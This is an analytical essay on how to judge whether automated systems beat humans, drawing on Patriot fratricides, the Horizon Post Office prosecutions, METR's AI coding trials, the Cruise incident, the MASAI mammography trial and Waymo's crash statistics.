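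The U.S. Army field manual *FM 3-01* (2020) allows crews to engage aircraft only manually, but ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles either manually or automatically. This rule protects only aircraft that the system recognises as aircraft, so on its own it would not have saved either aircraft in 2003. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the track that led to White's death as a ballistic missile. According to the manual, an anti-radiation missile can follow a path like an aeroplane's.

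The manual also requires an operator to validate engagements of ballistic missiles, even in automatic mode. This safeguard is much weaker if the operator has only the track on the screen and no other information to check it against.

A few years after the war, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the problems. Simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, who took part in the evaluation. The crews had not been properly trained for the test, so nobody could tell how much the software was to blame and how much the crews were. Testers also rewrote some of the exercises to suit the crews' abilities, which made the test less like war. Hawley's team came under great pressure to support the software's release anyway.

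In 2011, Hawley quoted the Pentagon's testing director, who had concluded from the most recent trial that Patriot needed more expert operators than the Army was training. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He gave no counts, so we can't tell whether such incidents had become rarer.

### Mistaking friends for enemies

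Bogosian argued that no army would field a weapon that couldn't tell friends from enemies, because it would attack its own side. The US Army kept using Patriot in automatic mode after tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, and it kept Patriot in service after the two shootdowns.

He could reply that Patriot fired on only a very small share of friendly aircraft and that human pilots also fire on their own side. Both points are fair, but they weaken his premise to the claim that armies reject weapons that attack their own side too often. What counts as too often depends on what else the weapon does, such as stopping missiles that people can't.

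The Army also suffered only part of the harm from these mistakes. The airmen killed were from the Royal Air Force and the US Navy, while the soldiers the batteries protected were often the Army's own.

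## Whether worse systems are noticed and withdrawn

Before an adopter withdraws a bad system, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the system. They also have to compare the system with the alternatives, since a harmful system may still be better than those. Then somebody with the power to stop using it has to want to. Competition can remove a bad system without any of these steps, but slowly and unreliably.

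Adopters may withdraw few worse systems even if each of the four steps is likely. If each step happens 70% of the time once the previous one has, they withdraw only 24% of worse systems. If they also withdraw 5% of better ones, by mistake or for unrelated reasons, a system's survival multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.95 / 0.76, or 1.25. That would raise the probability that it is better from 50% to 56%.

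American clinics kept using mammography software even after an unfavorable comparison. At the British Post Office, people took about twenty years to trace the harm to the computer system.

### Shortfalls at the Post Office

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which began installing it widely in 1999. In most branches it replaced accounts that managers had kept by hand. Many of these managers, called subpostmasters, were self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money.

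At the end of each accounting period, the manager counted the branch's cash and stock and compared them with the total the Horizon software had calculated. If Horizon had recorded a £2,000 deposit twice, its total would be £2,000 too high. The manager saw the shortfall immediately but couldn't tell its cause, because theft, a miscount and a software fault all produce the same figure. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records that could show which had caused the shortfall.

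The Post Office usually blamed the manager. It demanded the money and brought many of the prosecutions itself. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. The previous 11 years had 90 convictions, most of them after 1996, when the firm says Horizon came into use. The rate rose from about eight convictions a year to about 55.

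Such a jump after a change of software was a reason to suspect the software. But anyone who already believed Horizon was accurate could conclude that it was revealing thefts that had gone undetected under the paper accounts. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake about its fivefold rise in suspected fraud.

A system can be accurate for almost all accounts and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose that in one year 20 of 10,000 branch managers steal, and software faults create false shortfalls in 30 other branches. The accounts are correct in 99.7% of branches, but 30 of the 50 shortfalls are false. A judge who relied only on the system's general reliability would convict more innocent managers than guilty ones.

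In December 2019, a High Court judge ruled that faults in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls. More than 500 claimants had sued together, so they could pay for experts and obtain internal records of known faults, which few defendants could have managed alone. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, but the correction was still slow. Lord Beamish, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in a debate that a postmistress from Northumberland, whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, did not receive the letter overturning her conviction until February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

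### A presumption in favour of the computer

A rule of evidence made it harder for defendants to blame the software. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

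The legal presumption that a computer is right rests on the adoption inference, since it takes the computer's ordinary use as a reason to believe what it produced in a particular case. It grew out of an older presumption about mechanical instruments, which people use every day and which usually work. The rule isn't strictly a comparison between a computer and a person, but in the Horizon trials the computer's total contradicted the manager's account of what had happened. A court that presumed the computer was right was therefore in effect presuming that it was more reliable than the manager.

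The presumption resembles the weak reading because a defendant can rebut it, but for subpostmasters it often worked like the strong reading. Computer Weekly points out that they had to say how Horizon was unreliable without having access to the system, while the Post Office had no similar duty to reveal what might be wrong with it. To challenge Horizon's records, a defendant needed evidence of a fault, which could be found only by using those records.

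Some judges wouldn't even consider that the computer might be wrong. Lord Beamish read the transcript of a case against June Tooby, a postmistress in County Durham who used Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Tooby defended herself, told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why. According to Beamish, the judge dismissed her argument outright.

The law had previously put the burden on the other side. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer's statement had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and the presumption took its place in 2000, as Horizon was spreading. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to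 justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the section was repealed partly because the Post Office had asked for it, to make its prosecutions easier.

The presumption has a practical justification. Almost every criminal case now involves something a computer produced, and ministers in two successive governments argued that requiring proof would delay the courts. Trials would take much longer if prosecutors had to call an expert to certify every email. Baroness Kidron replied that such common evidence should not be allowed to "remain above the law".

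The law can treat different kinds of computer evidence differently. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the totals from an accounting program, and excluding what a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. It also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings, but these are harder to classify because a breathalyser, like an accounting program, calculates a result that the accused person can't check.

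### Where reform stands

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on the presumption. It was still evaluating the replies in February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, said she understood the problem but wanted to avoid unintended consequences, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

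Chakrabarti returned in March with a version that partly answered the worry about delay. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's record of that debate, Arbuthnot believed after meeting Levitt that she meant to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation. He also said that Levitt had sent him a letter describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and that criminal justice had not ground to a halt in those countries. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too.

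The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed a draft on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to establish in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debates. The draft's title in the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute, so it would leave the presumption in place.

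Even this draft was left out of the next round of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. They don't amend the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs. The presumption therefore still applies, although the convictions it helped to produce no longer stand. In March, Kidron had asked how somebody harmed by a glitch would prove it without proper access to the system, and the changes made since then don't address that problem.

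### Programmers who thought they were faster

Subpostmasters had good reason to suspect the system, but they couldn't prove it was at fault. Programmers who use AI tools are in a much better position. They choose the tool, watch it work and can stop using it at any time, so we might expect them to notice if it slowed them down.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

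The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer than they would have without it.

The study included so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add than it might have for a newcomer. They used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than the coding agents of late 2026, so the result isn't a reliable estimate of how AI affects programmers now.

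The gap between what the developers experienced and what they believed is more likely to last. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Waiting for a program to write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake less effort for less time. Most of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, perhaps for good reasons such as finding the work more pleasant, but their choice was not evidence that Cursor made them faster.

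A coding tool can also cause problems for its user's colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the individual gains had persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had all grown several times faster than those gains. These growth rates don't show that the teams lost overall, because a large percentage increase from a low starting level can still be small. But a developer who judged the tool only by the speed of their own work would miss these problems.

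### When nobody will work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The participants were ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both 95% intervals included no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. The estimate for the original developers had changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speed-up, though *Vibe Coding* describes it as essentially unchanged.

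METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures suggested, but it called the results "very weak evidence", as quoted in *Vibe Coding*. The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do about half their tasks by hand. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. It was also hard to time people who ran several AI agents at once.

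Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would halve the time needed for five of them and make no difference to the other five, so it would save 25% of the time overall. But the developer is unwilling to do the first five without AI, and submits only the other five to METR's study. METR randomly assigns those to be done with or without AI, measures everything correctly, and finds that AI saves no time.

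Random assignment can't correct this bias, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial. The better the tool is at a task, the less likely developers are to include it. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if developers overestimated AI and held back tasks on which it slowed them down.

The developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that they found the tools valuable, especially since METR was paying them. But the developers in the first trial also valued AI, and they were wrong about how it affected their speed. METR decided to redesign the experiment because it could no longer count on finding enough developers willing to work without the tools.

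After any successful adoption, staff can leave or lose practice, as Froomkin and colleagues feared would happen in medical diagnosis. An organisation that didn't record how well its staff performed before the change may then never be able to measure it, so it may be unable to show that the system is better even when it is.

### Code written and research accelerated

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code its staff contributed in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures show that the company uses Claude heavily, but not how much sooner it finishes anything. A team can write 45 times as much code without being 45 times as productive, and some of the code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

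There is separate evidence that the work has sped up. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

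Heavy use and a real gain went together in this case, but nobody could have worked out the size of the gain from the amount of use. Anthropic's engineers were contributing 45 times as much code, and its models were improving twice as fast. These figures measure different things over different periods, and only the second helps show whether research is moving faster than it did with less help from AI.

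METR's method also avoided the problem that had spoiled its second trial. It compared Anthropic with its own earlier pace, so nobody had to work without AI. But other things change over time too, such as the number of researchers and their computing power, so METR had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. A randomised trial would have separated these causes, but it would have required some of Anthropic's researchers to give up Claude.

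### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision, and the taxi then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

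California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers 22 days later, on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise stopped running driverless cars in the rest of the country, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

The harm was easy to see, and the car's cameras had recorded its cause. That might not have been enough if Cruise alone had decided who saw the recording. The department said that Cruise had first shown it a video ending at the initial stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that the company's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

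Federal rules also required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA, the road safety agency that investigated Tesla. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Mandatory reporting didn't guarantee an honest account, but several agencies had the right to ask about the same crash, which made an omission harder to keep up and riskier for the company. No outside body had a comparable right to inspect Horizon's records when a subpostmaster reported a shortfall.

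The department could also act immediately, without first winning a lawsuit or waiting for Cruise to agree. Its job was to protect the public, and it didn't lose fares when the cars stopped. The Post Office, by contrast, both owned the suspect system and prosecuted the people who complained about it. Lord Beamish estimated that it later spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself.

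Finally, the suspension caused little disruption in San Francisco because the city still had plenty of human taxi drivers. Similarly, American commanders limited the use of Patriot in 2003, when Iraq had almost stopped firing missiles. The Post Office had no alternative to Horizon and was still running it years after the 2019 judgment, because thousands of branches needed some way to keep their accounts.

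The department suspended Cruise's cars without showing that they were worse than human drivers. A human driver had caused the first collision that night and then fled. The department acted because it had found a dangerous fault in the cars and no longer trusted what the company told it. A driverless taxi company's keeping its permits under the same regulator is therefore better evidence that nobody has found such a fault than that its cars outperform human drivers. It will become weaker evidence of both if cities come to depend on driverless taxis. Once most human taxi drivers have found other work, a suspension would leave passengers stranded, which would give a regulator a reason to hesitate.

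## Studies that can establish superiority

Anyone who claims that an automated system is better than people needs a fair comparison of the two, although California did not have to compare Cruise's cars with human drivers before suspending them.

### What a convincing comparison needs

A convincing study specifies its human baseline and measures either the harm itself or something closely tied to it. For example, it might test whether a system misses fewer cancers than the two radiologists who now read each mammogram, rather than whether it is "better than doctors". Scratched bumpers, though easy to count, are a poor measure of safety, because an automated car could scratch fewer bumpers than human drivers do and still kill more people.

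The system and the humans also need exposure of the same kind and amount, because a million miles on quiet roads is an easier test than a million miles downtown. Assigning cases at random is the surest way to achieve this. If drivers choose when to switch on Autopilot, the crash figures partly reflect those choices. Researchers who can't assign cases at random have to match the two sides on everything that affects the outcome, but they can match only on recorded factors.

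The study has to be large enough, and the number of harmful events matters more than the number of cases. If the system and the humans each have 100 harmful events, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about 0.76 to 1.32. With 10 each, it runs from 0.42 to 2.40, so one could be twice as dangerous as the other without the study detecting it.

Researchers should also fix their plan in advance. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference, even if the machine and the people perform identically. Finally, outsiders should be able to check the data. The claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40% lasted as long as it did partly because the agency refused to release the mileage data.

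### Sweden's breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial that tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. They later excluded 19, which left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the group without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

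In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

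ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier reports from the trial, which found that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. But some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The researchers followed the women whom screening had cleared, which avoided the missing outcomes that make bail decisions hard to study.

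| Result | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, which required the top of that interval to be below 1.20, and the AI group narrowly met it. A 20% increase would mean about 3.5 more interval cancers for every 10,000 women, and the results suggest an increase that large is unlikely.

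The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval includes 1, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if AI had no effect. AusDoc's headline therefore overstates the result, as does ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which also presents the 12% reduction as a finding. The whole trial had only about 175 interval cancers. If AI reduces them by 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

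The evidence of superiority is stronger for sensitivity, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. But sensitivity can rise even if no interval cancers are prevented. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%, so most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

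Some of those cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped the women. Others might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which have spread into nearby tissue, but not for non-invasive ones. This suggests that AI wasn't mainly finding harmless abnormalities. The trial has not yet shown whether using AI reduces deaths.

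MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with pairs of radiologists who didn't. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show how well the AI would do alone. Its results don't cover a hospital that lets the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting mammograms by risk from the benefit of marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both.

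For a Swedish hospital, though, two radiologists are the right comparison, because the AI would replace them. The hospital can expect to cut reading by nearly half without many more false alarms, and interval cancers are unlikely to rise by as much as a fifth. That's a good reason to adopt the program even if it prevents no interval cancers. American clinics had no comparable evidence when they bought the older mammography software.

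### A human baseline for driverless taxis

Waymo can't easily run a trial like this. A city could randomly assign each taxi order to a driverless car or a human driver, but injuries are so rare that the trial would have to cover many millions of miles. Researchers instead compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

Waymo says on its public safety page that it takes human crashes from police reports and human mileage from state traffic estimates, for the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because nearly all its driverless miles so far have been on ordinary streets.

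The method then adjusts for place. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles in the suburbs and four in the city centre, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, so their average rate is 1.75. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, people who drove in the same places would have a rate of 3.4, which is the fairer baseline. Waymo does this calculation with small squares of the map.

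People also fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Correcting for this means dividing the recorded number by 0.68, which raises the human injury crash rate by 47%. Waymo makes this correction for injuries but not for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which it has no good estimate of underreporting.

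Crash rates also depend on whether a study counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's figures count crashed vehicles, so the human figures must too. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by human mileage would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

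### What the comparison found

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmarks that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag, or caused a suspected serious injury or death. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with airbag deployments (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types in the study was significantly more common with Waymo.

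In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported results for just over 220 million miles driven up to the end of March. Its newest update covers 271.3 million miles up to the end of June, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars drove about 50 million miles in those three months, nearly as many as in the whole peer-reviewed study. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo published, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

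| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The main doubts concern whether the human baseline is right and whether outsiders can trust the data.

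### Who did the study

Waymo's researchers wrote the peer-reviewed study, so independent work is especially valuable. The best independent study so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To account for human crashes missing from police records, its three researchers removed Waymo's trivial crashes rather than estimate the missing human ones. They read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

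By this method, Waymo had 64 crashes that people would or might have reported, and its crash rate was 68% below the human rate (60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3% higher. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect differences in which crashes reach police records.

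In San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to location, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. But Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% below even the lower baseline, although it includes minor injuries that a person might not have reported. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many fewer they have.

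The institute's study isn't fully independent, since it uses Waymo's mileage and crash reports. But Waymo publishes its mileage by area and lists the federal report behind every crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or look for missing crashes. NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves crashes out, and it fined Cruise for an incomplete report.

Researchers have also agreed on a set of good practices, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that, under the checklist, studies should match crash outcomes and mileage while accounting for geography, road type and driving conditions. The checklist's first author, Scanlon, also led the work on Waymo's human baseline, so following it doesn't prove that a study is independent. The checklist is useful because it is public, so critics can use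 it to see what a study is missing.

Crash descriptions need more caution than crash counts because the companies write them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a reporter's review of 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, many of which involved bad mistakes by other drivers. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how a company's wording can influence a reader. Jang used a language model to classify who had hit whom in federal crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit someone else, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

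Waymo's headline results avoid this problem by counting crashes regardless of fault. They also address the worry that a cautious car might brake suddenly and be hit from behind. In the institute's study, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

### Which drivers, and which cars

A Streetsblog USA headline calls the average driver a low bar. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but the company can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

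It is still possible to estimate a rough minimum for the number of serious crashes that sober, attentive drivers would have had over Waymo's miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, says that 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol, 10% distraction and 2.5% tiredness. Removing all of these would leave at least 46.5% of fatal crashes. If the same were true of serious injuries, these drivers would have had at least 27 serious crashes, nine times as many as Waymo. Also excluding speeding and beginners would lower the figure.

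Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that took this into account. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Newer cars therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

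Empty cars complicate the comparison more seriously. A human-driven car always contains someone who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study involved an empty car. Jang found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. This figure doesn't measure how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

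Empty miles also reduce the benefit per trip. If a taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile driven becomes a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger. That would still be a large benefit for someone who would otherwise have driven, but a driverless trip that replaces a walk or a train journey adds a car to the road. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public.

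Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. More than three-quarters of the miles date from after January 2025, so the oldest versions have little influence on the average, but a good average can't show that the latest update is safe. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests each version before release. Waymo currently has about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that rate, the extra 11 a month would probably be noticeable within a month or two. But Waymo has had only three serious crashes in all its driverless miles, so the rate of serious crashes could double and go unnoticed for years.

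The results also apply only to the places and conditions in the data. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The cars can ask remote staff for advice, so the safety record reflects both the cars and the staff. That record doesn't carry over to other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash.

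Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (July 2024) called the safety advantages of driverless cars aspirational and unproven. The headline of journalist David Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) still expressed that doubt. The doubt is now hard to justify for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, but it is reasonable for deaths.

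Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply that human-driven cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. At most three of Waymo's crashes in the "serious injury or death" category were fatal, leaving aside any for which it couldn't get a police report. But if Waymo were as deadly as human drivers, it would still have three or fewer fatal crashes 15% of the time.

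### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has a probability r of causing a death in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is:

> (1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest death rate that is still plausible, we can ask when a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

> e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

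Showing that automated cars are modestly safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, then over 5 billion miles people would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by 6 or 7 through luck, so a difference of 11 is barely large enough to be convincing. The cars would have about a 50% chance of failing to show that they are safer. For an 80% chance of showing it, they would have to drive 11 billion miles.

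Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of miles is:

> n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))²

H is the human death rate per mile and L is the car's lower rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the formula squares the gap between H and L, halving the gap requires about four times as many miles. Detecting a 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles.

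Large improvements are much easier to show. If a car caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of proving that it was safer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock called driving enough miles before selling the cars an "impossible proposition". At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 580 million early in 2028, but it would do so by carrying paying passengers, so they were right that the proof would have to come after deployment.

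The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of test questions with one that does so half as often. Showing that the second is safer would take about 3,700 questions for each model. HarmBench, a widely used test with 400 questions, would detect the difference only 19% of the time. Yet by the rule of three, a model that answers all 400 safely probably gives unsafe answers less than 0.75% of the time. A test can therefore be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's rate of unsafe answers but far too small to show that the model is safer than another.

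### Learning from use

If rare harms show up only in use, someone must deploy a system before knowing whether it is better than people. RAND researchers have argued that waiting for certainty could lead to more deaths than it prevents. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for comparing early and late release. Kalra and Groves argue that focusing on safety on the day of release can hide a tradeoff between small risks now and larger gains later.

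Suppose driverless cars could take over driving that now kills 1,000 people a year. They start out 10% safer than people and become ten percentage points safer each year because engineers learn from what happens on the road. In eight years they save 3,600 lives. A company that waits to deploy its cars until they are 80% safer saves none of those lives, and may take longer to reach 80% because it learns less. If the cars instead start out 10% more dangerous than people and improve at the same rate, they cause 100 extra deaths in the first year, match human drivers in the second, and still save a net 2,000 lives over eight years.

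The argument depends on the cars improving through use. If they stay 10% more dangerous, they cause 100 extra deaths every year. The argument also requires a rough estimate of how safe the cars are at the start, which is hard to make for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave. Early crashes can also set the technology back. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one by Uber and one by Cruise, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

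*AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes two opposing comparisons between driverless cars and drug trials. A neurosurgeon wrote that researchers end a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo, and that driverless cars had reached that point. A critic of the industry replied that regulators would halt a drug trial in which so many people had died. But deaths alone don't show that a drug is harmful, because patients die without it too. As one of Schneier's readers pointed out, a trial has to compare deaths with the treatment to deaths without it.

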